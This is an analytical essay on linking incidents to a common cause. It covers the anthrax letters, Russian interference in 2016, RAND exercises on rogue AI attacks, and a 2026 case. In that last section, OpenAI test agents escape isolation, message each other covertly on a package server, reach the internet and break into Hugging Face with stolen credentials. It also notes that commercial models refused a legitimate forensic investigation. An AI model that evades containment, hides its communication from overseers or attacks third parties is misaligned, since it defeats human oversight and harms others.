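The first letters came a week after the attacks, and people were right to doubt that this was a coincidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that al-Qaeda would have had a 50% chance of posting its anthrax that week. A sender with no interest in the attacks might have had a 2% chance of choosing it, or about one week in a year. The timing is then 25 times more probable if al-Qaeda was the sender.

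A third possibility was that someone else had used the attacks as cover, or acted because of them. That person would also have posted the letters soon afterwards, say with a probability of 40%, and would have had good reason to add the date and the slogans. The likelihood ratio between al-Qaeda and this opportunist is only 1.25. The timing was good evidence that the attacks had influenced the sender, but it did little to identify the sender.

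Suspecting al-Qaeda was still reasonable in October 2001. The group had just killed thousands of people and wanted biological weapons, so it was a likely suspect even before considering the letters. Their timing and slogans added much less evidence than they seemed to.

The 40% figure also rests on the assumption that an opportunist could have had the spores ready in time. If they took months to prepare, somebody who had the idea on 11 September could not have posted them a week later. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), an outside review requested by the FBI, could not settle this point. It concluded that preparation might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

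### How the FBI came to name Bruce Ivins

The rare strain, Ames, suggested that the anthrax came from a laboratory. The FBI listed everyone it could find with access to Ames and made preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people. One of them was Steven Hatfill, who had worked from 1997 to 1999 at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Eight people gave the FBI his name in the first four months. He had commissioned a report on anthrax sent by post and had refilled a prescription for an anthrax antibiotic two days before each mailing. In August 2002 he became publicly known as a person of interest.

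All of this turned out to have innocent explanations. Hatfill had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people in biodefence often wrote such scenarios for training. When investigators examine a thousand people this closely, they are likely to find somebody with several suspicious coincidences in their life.

The FBI used genetic evidence to clear Hatfill. Some bacteria from the letters formed unusual-looking colonies, and scientists developed tests for four of the mutations responsible. They then tested samples of the Ames strain from the laboratories known to hold it. Of 1,059 usable samples, eight had all four mutations. According to the Department of Justice, the only complete matches came from a flask labelled RMR-1029 and cultures grown from it. Hatfill had never had access to the flask. Its keeper was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute.

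Investigators decided in 2007 that the flask was the source, and then considered everyone who could have used it. They found that Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing. He did not usually do this, and he could not explain why he had. His vaccine programme had been in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. Investigators also believed that he had submitted misleading samples of his own anthrax. The letters came from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, near the premises of a sorority he had been obsessed with for decades.

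Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010 and named him as the only culprit, but no court ever tested the evidence.

If the FBI was right, the sender was an American who wrote the letters to look like the work of Islamist terrorists. He would then have used the attacks of 11 September as an opportunity and a disguise, and would have invented the link that people saw between the hijackers and the sender of the letters.

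### What the science could establish

The National Research Council agreed that the bacteria were the Ames strain, that nobody had genetically engineered them, and that no evidence showed anyone had added a substance to help them spread. It had no good explanation for the amount of silicon in the New York Post letter. On the main question, it found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it. Even if the bacteria came from the flask, someone must have grown more of them before mailing them. The council also thought the genetic evidence that Ivins had submitted a misleading sample was weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed.

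The flask match is difficult to assess because nobody knew how often unrelated cultures would show the same mutations, so nobody could calculate a reliable likelihood ratio. Only eight of 1,059 samples matched, but this doesn't establish that the combination was rare, because laboratories had shared and mixed their stocks, several samples might have come from one flask, and the instructions for taking samples were imprecise. The same mutations might also arise independently when people grow Ames, in which case the letters could match the flask without having come from it. The council found that the FBI had not rigorously explored this possibility.

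The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar weaknesses. Its report *Anthrax* (2014) concluded that the genetic tests were generally sound, though one of the four contractors had skipped a key check. The FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results, had not controlled the sampling strictly enough, and did not fully understand how the mutations arose.

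Neither review concluded that Ivins was innocent, and neither assessed the police work. The Associated Press (2011) quoted Alice Gast, who chaired the council's committee, as calling the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had also relied on a traditional investigation. That answer is fair but incomplete, because the FBI had used the flask to decide whom to investigate most closely. If the flask was not the source, lack of access to it would not clear anyone.

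The council also left a small doubt about whether al-Qaeda was involved. Late in its work, it learned that investigators had taken samples at an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some tests had found traces of Ames DNA, but the results were inconsistent and no anthrax grew from the samples. The council did not review the classified material and recommended that it be reviewed.

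## Russian interference in the US election of 2016

The Russian government interfered in the US presidential election of 2016, and American officials recognised its work one part at a time. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, stole emails from the Democratic Party and released them. Russian hackers also probed the election systems of many states and got into a few voter registration databases. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a private company in St Petersburg, used thousands of social media accounts to pose as Americans.

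The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the interference for more than three years and interviewed over 200 witnesses, according to the office of Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman. The second volume of its report, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019), covers social media, and the third (2020) covers the government's response. Both volumes draw on the indictments and final report of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the interference.

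| Date | Part | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 to 2016 | Emails | The FBI repeatedly warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC) about hackers |
| April and June 2015 | Social media | The Guardian and The New York Times Magazine described the IRA's work |
| 14 June 2016 | Emails | The Washington Post reported the break-in at the DNC |
| 22 July 2016 | Emails | WikiLeaks published about 20,000 DNC emails |
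| 15 August 2016 | State systems | The homeland security secretary urged all 50 states to protect their systems |
| 5 September 2016 | Interference in general | President Obama warned President Putin in person |
| 7 October 2016 | Emails and state systems | The government blamed Russia for the thefts but not for the probing |
| 17 to 19 October 2016 | Social media | An FBI contractor collected data on 13 pro-Russian Twitter accounts |
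| 8 November 2016 | | Election day |
| 6 January 2017 | All three | Intelligence agencies published a joint assessment that barely mentioned the IRA |
| 6 September 2017 | Social media | Facebook disclosed accounts linked to the IRA |
| 16 February 2018 | Social media | Mueller's indictment of the IRA |
| 13 July 2018 | Emails and state systems | Mueller's indictment of GRU officers |

### Who saw each part

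The FBI knew about the hackers at the DNC long before the White House did. Most of the officials the committee interviewed first heard of the break-in from the Washington Post. The story appeared only because the DNC had taken it to the newspaper. The officials assumed the break-in was ordinary espionage. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, thought the FBI should handle it with the campaigns.

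That was a sensible first guess, since foreign spies had targeted earlier presidential campaigns too. But the day after the story appeared, somebody calling himself Guccifer 2.0 began publishing the DNC's documents. Mueller later found that the GRU controlled this persona and the website DCLeaks. Hardly any officials had considered that Russia might publish what it stole, although in 2014 someone had posted a phone call between two American diplomats on YouTube a week after the Russians intercepted it. As late as mid-July, the intelligence agencies generally did not think that Russia was running a campaign against the election.

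The states run American elections, so they owned the systems the hackers probed. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could advise the states but not give them orders. When its secretary, Jeh Johnson, telephoned state officials on 15 August, he said he knew of no specific or credible threat to the election systems themselves. By 1 October he was saying publicly that hackers had got into some of them. The full extent took much longer to establish. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senators Find 'Ample Evidence' of Russian Campaign Against 2016 Election* (2018) reported the Senate committee's count of at least 18 targeted states, and possibly three more.

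Journalists were the first outsiders to describe the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Former employees told them about 12-hour shifts, quotas for posts and daily instructions on which opinions to spread. Even so, the company remained largely unknown to the US government until well after the election. In October 2016 the FBI had a contractor study 13 openly pro-Russian Twitter accounts, which had about 1.5 million followers and were circulating the stolen emails. Nobody appears to have told Twitter about this work before the vote.

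Facebook exchanged information with law enforcement, but mainly when Facebook itself had found something. Its security staff were looking for hackers, and in the summer of 2016 they noticed that a group connected with the GRU was using fake personas to pass stolen documents to journalists. A paper Facebook published in April 2017 described organised deception on its site but not the IRA's operation, which the company had not yet found. It then identified 470 IRA accounts, groups and pages, and its disclosure that September led Twitter, Google, Tumblr and others to search their own records and find more.

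### The statement of 7 October

In the summer of 2016, CIA director John Brennan gave the White House intelligence that changed its view of the break-in. Until August, the administration had treated the cyber and geopolitical sides of Russia's activity as separate issues. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that this division may have kept officials from seeing the whole threat.

Their first public description of it was a joint statement by DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. DHS and ODNI (2016) were "confident" that the Russian government had directed the email thefts. They were a little more guarded about the releases, calling them "consistent with the methods and motivations of Russian-directed efforts". But they concluded that both the thefts and the releases were meant to interfere with the election, and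 that only Russia's most senior officials could have authorised them.

In the next paragraph, the agencies said that most of the probing of state systems had come from servers operated by a Russian company, but that they could not yet attribute it to the Russian government. This was careful reasoning, because a company's servers can have many users and are therefore weak evidence that incidents share a source. The statement thus linked the thefts with the releases, mentioned the probing without linking it to them, and left out the third part of the interference, the false accounts on American social media.

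The agencies had also divided the drafting, with the intelligence agencies writing about the emails and DHS about the states. Mueller's indictment of July 2018 covered both subjects, charging GRU officers over the stolen emails and describing GRU hackers examining county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida.

Officials acted on the possible link before they were certain of it. They raised both the contents of the October statement and the probing with Russia, over a communications channel set up for cyber incidents. Because the message was private, they could raise a suspicion that they were not ready to assert in public. Russia denied any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

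### Protecting the vote first

Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, said the main fears were that Russia would release more information, real or forged, and that it would interfere with voter registration or vote counting, which the White House considered the more important concern. Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, worried that hackers would alter registration records on a large scale and cause chaos at polling places. Officials did not know how far the hackers could go, so they planned for the worst.

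They therefore concentrated on helping the states secure their systems, which was worth doing whoever was trying to get into the voter databases. Johnson also considered designating election systems as critical infrastructure, which would have given the states easier access to federal help, but several states objected to what they saw as federal interference. He put the idea off until January 2017 and meanwhile offered nearly the same services on a voluntary basis.

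By 10 October, 33 states and 11 county or local agencies had asked for help. The election was 29 days away, and finding and fixing weaknesses took at least three weeks, so agencies that had not yet asked had little time to spare. The hackers did less than officials had feared, as the title of SC Media's *Russian-sponsored hackers could have modified U.S. voter data, but didn't* (2019) indicates. That doesn't mean officials were wrong to prioritize the voter rolls, since they could still protect those but could do little about emails that were already in Russian hands.

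There was no comparable effort on social media. The committee said this was partly because no one in the intelligence agencies had been clearly assigned to detect such campaigns. The FBI later set up a task force on foreign influence, which the government has since disbanded. In 2016 officials could at least have given the platforms the names of suspicious accounts and asked them to look for others.

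The data that companies later gave the Senate Intelligence Committee included about 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets by the IRA, though not all were from 2016. The IRA became more active after the election, when its Instagram activity rose by 238%. The companies did not finish removing the accounts in this data until the autumn of 2017. These numbers measure how much the IRA published and provide little evidence about whether it changed anybody's vote.

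The gap also affected how officials judged their own warnings to Moscow. They had decided not to punish Russia before the election unless they found further interference. Rice told the committee that they saw no sign of new hacking or falsified information, and several officials believed the warnings had worked. But GRU hackers were still probing county election websites in October, and days before the vote they sent more than 100 emails containing malicious software to election officials and organisations in Florida. The IRA was also still posting. Officials had made their response depend on evidence they were poorly placed to see.

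### Reasons for caution

Obama was campaigning for Clinton almost every day that autumn, while her opponent, Donald Trump, was telling voters that the election was rigged. Any announcement that Russia was working against Clinton would have looked to many people like an attempt to help her. Officials also thought that a public warning might serve Russia's aims by making voters doubt the result.

They sought support from both parties, and on 8 September they asked congressional leaders for a joint statement. Monaco recalled Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, telling the security officials to be careful not to be used. Richard Burr, the committee's Republican chairman, remembered McConnell asking whether such a statement would add to public doubts about the election. Two leading Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Adam Schiff, publicly blamed Russia on 22 September. Six days later,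 the leaders of both parties sent state election officials a letter that referred to "malefactors" and did not mention Russia.

Officials were also afraid that punishing Russia before the vote would provoke it to do something worse. They wanted a conclusion they would not have to retract, and a retraction weeks before an election could have been very damaging. In September, the FBI's director, James Comey, had proposed writing a newspaper article about the interference. By October he thought it was too late for the FBI to sign the joint statement, although he agreed with it. The bureau joined the accusation on 29 December, in the *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016).

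These were good reasons to take care over a public accusation, but they are less convincing as reasons for keeping the government's own specialists out of the discussion. Brennan's intelligence was so sensitive that Rice limited the early meetings to a handful of senior officials. The State, Defense and Treasury departments joined only in September. Daniel and the White House's senior directors for Russia and for intelligence programmes did not see the intelligence until after the election. Daniel's team had been preparing possible responses since June, without knowing that Rice's group was doing the same. When Rice found out, the White House told his team to concentrate on defence.

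The senators disagreed about how much of this to excuse. Five Republicans on the committee called the administration's response "inept" and said that a strong one had been possible despite the constraints. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, thought the administration should have briefed the full intelligence committees and should not have made its warnings depend on Republican agreement. Both criticisms benefit from hindsight, but officials could have given the briefings Wyden wanted at the time without making a public accusation.

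In December Obama ordered the agencies to put everything they knew into one document. Rice said their earlier assessments had been "relatively piecemeal". The resulting assessment, of January 2017, mentioned the IRA only in passing; as in Oregon, combining the files could not supply evidence that was missing from all of them.

### One actor or several?

The GRU is part of the Russian armed forces. The IRA belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with government catering contracts. The two organisations worked separately towards related ends, so whether they had one "coordinating cause" depends on how much direction the term requires.

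In the tightest arrangement, a single commander would plan and time every operation. In a looser one, a sponsor might choose the aim and provide support, but let each group choose its own methods. Both fit the definition of a coordinating cause, because someone is directing the incidents to serve their own ends. A group that guesses what a powerful patron would like and acts without being asked is a borderline case. Groups that happen to want the same result have no coordinating cause.

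The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the Russian government "tasked and supported" the IRA's interference. This wording suggests that the government backed the IRA's work but did not necessarily direct it. The committee based its finding on Prigozhin's relationship with the Kremlin, the aim and scope of the IRA's work, and the work's similarity to other Russian interference. Matching aims are weak evidence of direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a businessman under orders would have supported the Kremlin's preferred candidate 95% of the time, and one trying to please the Kremlin on his own initiative would have done so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2. Prigozhin's ties to the government are more informative, but several passages about them are redacted in the published volume, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

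The IRA's activity doesn't look like half of a tightly timed plan. It sent two people to the United States to gather information in 2014, and most of its posts were about race, immigration, gun rights and other divisive subjects rather than the election. Its activity also surged after the vote, which suggests that it had aims beyond influencing the result.

Similar content could have misled an analyst about which organization was responsible. The IRA aimed more of its material at African Americans than at any other group. But the GRU ran a Twitter account that appeared to belong to someone in Baltimore and used the hashtag BlacksAgainstHillary. An analyst who saw only its posts might easily have attributed it to the IRA. Mueller's investigators found that the GRU had operated it from the same computer as the DCLeaks account. The shared computer connected it with the stolen emails, which its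 subject matter could not have done.

WikiLeaks is harder to classify. It published emails that the GRU had stolen, but American officials disagreed about whether it was a legitimate news outlet or a hostile organisation. A publisher can serve someone else's plan without taking instructions or even knowing who supplied the material, so the releases can be part of the Russian operation whether or not Russia directed WikiLeaks.

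A practical test is whether somebody could have stopped all the incidents by giving an order. If Putin could have stopped both the GRU and the IRA, it made sense for Obama to treat them as one problem when he warned Putin. The same test helps with several copies of an AI system, which may be following one copy's plan or may behave alike only because they had the same training. In the second case, the incidents share a cause, but no actor is coordinating them.

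Investigators still needed to treat the GRU and the IRA as separate organisations, because finding one's accounts would not necessarily lead them to the other's. Sanctions also had to name specific people or organisations. After the election, Monaco found that the sanctions packages already prepared named people whom officials could not connect with the 2016 campaign, and she asked the agencies to find people they could connect with it. The sanctions of December 2016 named the GRU, four of its officers, three companies that supported it and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Treasury did not sanction Prigozhin and his companies for election interference until March 2018.

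## RAND's 2025 exercise on an attack by unknown AI agents

In the spring of 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, began running an exercise about a single attack. American officials had one obvious suspect for the several incidents in 2016, but participants in this exercise had to consider several, including AI agents that nobody controlled. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups handled the exercise over two months.

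The exercise belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that, on one common definition, could do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's researchers expect the government to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises, so they want officials to think about some of those crises beforehand. They adapted RAND's "Day After" format, which researchers first used to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of the format in 1995 about a conflict with Iran.

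### The two turns

Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. An expert briefed the players and answered questions. They then discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared and recommended what the president should do.

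In the first turn, players learned of a cyberattack on the United States that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It had disrupted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. Nobody in the story knew who was responsible. The government was considering whether to take military action against the suspected states and whether to shut down digital systems to contain AI agents.

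The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their motives. The players reconsidered their earlier advice and discussed what to do next.

The four groups were quite different from one another:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
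| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience. RAND invited current officials from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The list does not include the health department or the Department of Homeland Security.

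### China as enemy or partner

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

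Smith and colleagues describe these responses as mutually incompatible, but they conflict mostly over China. Two of the three need its help, and the third treats it as the enemy. A president who had ruled out China but couldn't tell whether terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible would still have a fairly clear reason to call Beijing first.

The suspects also overlap. If a Chinese laboratory built an agent and lost control of it, "China" and "a rogue AI" would both be partly right answers. Participants saw this difficulty and asked for ways to find out who had made or owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. They learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, but that did not settle either question.

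How sure would the president need to be before mobilising? That depends on the harm each mistake would do. If p is the probability that China did it, mobilising has the lower expected harm when

p × harm of failing to mobilise against a guilty China > (1 − p) × harm of mobilising against an innocent China

Suppose the second mistake is three times as harmful as the first, because it destroys the cooperation needed to contain the agents. Mobilising then makes sense only if p is above 75%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Officials who agree about the evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to mobilise. Faster attribution would help only if it moved p across an official's threshold.

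Players also disagreed about China in another exercise in the series, which involved no attack. They learned that China had a programme to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Views like these would probably cause some of the disagreement in a real crisis, and a forensic report would not change them.

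Uncertainty can also make a government either more cautious or more aggressive. In other cyber games, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was behind the attack (The Republic of Agora, 2025). In the Robot Insurgency runs, players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. An unexplained attack creates both kinds of uncertainty, so it's hard to predict whether a real committee would wait or act aggressively.

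### Measures that do not depend on the attacker

The players also looked for things to do before they knew who was responsible. They called these no-regret responses and identified three:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that might be dangerous.

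The first option is easy to justify but slow. In 2016, finding and fixing weaknesses in a state's election systems took at least three weeks, while the Robot Insurgency story covers about one week. The third option has few drawbacks as long as no one carries it out.

Isolating data centres is less clearly a no-regret measure, because businesses and public services may depend on them. The players knew that their emergency measures could do serious social and economic damage, and they asked for estimates of it. They also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

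In this exercise, a measure was "no-regret" if it made sense whoever the attacker was, and the players could assume there was one. If the cause had been a vendor's faulty update, cutting off data centres might have made the outages worse. The three measures also would not treat patients or slow an outbreak.

### What the players asked for

Many participants thought the government's present capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. They therefore mostly asked for things that would have to be built beforehand.

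Participants wanted a team that could quickly study an unfamiliar AI model, trace its origin and develop countermeasures. Much of the necessary talent works at AI companies, so some suggested partnering with them. The government would also depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing. In 2016, Facebook and the states similarly held much of the evidence about Russian interference.

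All four groups wanted to be able to shut down selected machines and networks without shutting down everything. That would require agreements with the companies that make and run them, including companies abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since software switches might not work once an agent had taken over. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights risks of putting such switches in so many products.

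Players in every run also asked for backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China about rogue AI. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. Suggestions for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Those weapons would probably also damage the infrastructure that players were trying to save.

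Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, but neither could agree. Some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response.

### What the exercise can show

The briefing presented the incidents as parts of one cyberattack, so the players never had to decide whether separate reports belonged together. In a real attack, the deaths in Los Angeles might first have looked like traffic accidents, while a water company dealt with a faulty pump and a warehouse with a broken robot.

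The runs are good evidence that people in these roles want to know who the attacker is and would act differently depending on the answer, but the exercise did not test whether they could identify the attacker correctly. The first briefing contained no information about who was responsible, and the players were given the answer a week later. Real investigators may wait much longer. The proof in Oregon took more than a year, and the Department of Justice did not close the anthrax case until 2010.

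Players were also primed to consider an AI. They had come to an exercise about AGI, many of them because they worked on AI policy, and the first-turn scenario mentioned containing AI agents. Officials who were not expecting an AI might take much longer to consider it. The organisers also wrote the courses of action, including military options, so the players did not have to identify the tension between fighting China and working with it entirely by themselves.

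Four runs is also a small sample. If only half of all such groups would raise a particular point, all four would still raise it one time in sixteen. The groups were not independent samples, since they played nearly the same scenario and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or similar organisations. Smith and colleagues report how many groups discussed some points, but not how many people held each view. They also combine the results, so readers can't tell whether the officials in the fourth run reasoned differently from the junior analysts who dominated the third.

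RAND analysts selected the main issues from notes of the discussions, including points that participants had only implied. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas but a poor way to measure how common they are, and RAND doesn't claim to have measured that. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the series as "not prediction but preparedness". The researchers have suggested that future runs might let players attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those groups with groups that lack this ability would better test how useful attribution is.

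Smith and colleagues also leave open whether the AI agents in the scenario shared a plan. They describe many agents but often refer to "a rogue AI agent" when they report the discussion. If the agents were behaving alike without a shared plan, capturing or negotiating with one of them would do little about the rest. The players asked for a better understanding of a rogue agent's motives, but they would first have needed to know how many sets of motives there were.

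### Other exercises

Viral Uplift is the RAND exercise closest to the outbreak strand. In it, an accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in Robot Insurgency. Players' top request was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated how much AI changes the biological threat, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

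Those questions are about what to do once officials know that AI is involved. Players in Robot Insurgency did not know this during the first turn, so it is the better test of acting under uncertainty, even though it has fewer runs. Girven also says that later reports would cover scenarios including Cyber Surprise.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, even though the scenario identified the model. They would have had even more to debate if the source had been unknown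 and there had been three kinds of incident.

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a July 2026 exercise that combined attacks on infrastructure with misinformation. In the game, members of Congress defended the United States during a crisis over Taiwan, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and misinformation. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports at first and later moved to the software that schedules and routes cargo. The players knew from the start who their opponent was, so they did not have to link the attacks or work out who was behind them.

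None of these exercises, as their organisers describe them, combines an outbreak, outages and influence campaigns. Governments do not publish all their exercises, so somebody may have tried this combination privately.

Linking incidents is also awkward to test in a game. The Cipher Brief advises people who design cyber wargames to tell participants exactly what the game is testing. That is usually sensible, but players who know they are looking for a connection will look much harder than a health department or a power company would in an ordinary week. A fairer test would put the health, cyber and intelligence players in separate rooms, give each group only its own reports mixed with many routine ones, and let them decide whether to contact the others. In some runs, the incidents would have to be unrelated, because otherwise a player who always blamed a single actor would get a perfect score.

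## The AI agent intrusions of 2026

The players in RAND's exercise learned at the start that their incidents were connected. In July 2026, two companies had to work that out for themselves. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that unknown AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later discovered that agents in one of its own tests had broken into its research network. On 20 July the companies compared a few details and realised that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out both intrusions.

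An AI agent is a running copy of a model that can use software tools and work through a long task with little human direction. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a specified flaw. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But the agents found a way to exchange messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they also used that server to get online.

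| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server | |
| About 26 May | A team sees agents using the messages and reaching the internet | Agents create files using leaked user credentials |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to agents in ExploitGym, and the test continues | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the package server, and shut it down | |
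| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards | |
| 11 to 13 July | | Agents break into production systems until staff lock them out |
| 16 July | | The company discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert leads responders to a breach of OpenAI's own systems | |
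| 20 July | Responders report stolen credentials to Hugging Face | Staff find that they have already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | The company publicly names its own models as the attackers | |

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which begins earlier, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and ends at 14:14 on 13 July. The two accounts are compatible because Hugging Face included the agents' preparations on other companies' systems in its count of about 17,600 actions, while OpenAI dated the break-in from the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face machine. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of those actions took place on 11 July.

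The sources disagree about when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, lists the contact under 16 July. OpenAI's written report gives the date as 17 July, the day after the disclosure.

### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had closed the flaws that let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and informed the police. It did not know which model the agents were using or who was running them.

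Hugging Face considered both a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions and a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Either would suggest that someone had chosen to attack the company. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of its own test. This omission is understandable, since OpenAI itself calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation.

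Software built on language models flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face then used other models to reconstruct the attack from the log in hours rather than the days it would normally have needed. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Investigators learned from the log what the agents had done and which credentials they had touched, but could not tell from it why the agents had broken in.

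The disclosure advised users to replace their access credentials but did not list any accounts or server names that another company could look for in its own records. Withholding such details can make sense during an investigation, but readers at OpenAI had only a general description to compare with what they knew. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name a developer.

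### The matching traces

OpenAI found the connection in a different way. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package server. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that day. They also found that agents had been storing files in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Some of those files contained Hugging Face credentials.

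On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account at Organization 1, so the companies had three kinds of trace in common.

Some of these traces were stronger evidence than others. Some Hugging Face credentials had been exposed on the public internet, where two unrelated intruders could both have found them. OpenAI does not say whether the two matching credentials were among these. The login for the storage account had also leaked publicly. The name of OpenAI's internal server was harder to explain as coincidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it.

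Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a single incident were 1 to 20 before the companies spoke. If unrelated intruders would hold the same credentials one time in ten, the match raises the odds to 1 to 2. If an unrelated attack on Hugging Face would involve OpenAI's server one time in 500, its involvement raises them to 250 to 1. In OpenAI's account, the credentials likewise made a single incident possible, and the other two traces then supported it.

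Odds as high as 250 to 1 would have shown only that the two breaches were linked. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have used its server to attack Hugging Face and left the same traces. OpenAI could rule this out because it had transcripts, which record what each agent wrote, did and received. Hugging Face had good evidence of the damage, but OpenAI held nearly all the evidence about who had caused it.

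### Why OpenAI did not find it sooner

OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' behaviour well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, responders correctly traced an alert to agents that were using the package server to communicate, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained full control of the server. They rebuilt it, cancelled the credentials, told the manufacturer about the flaw and let the tests resume two days later.

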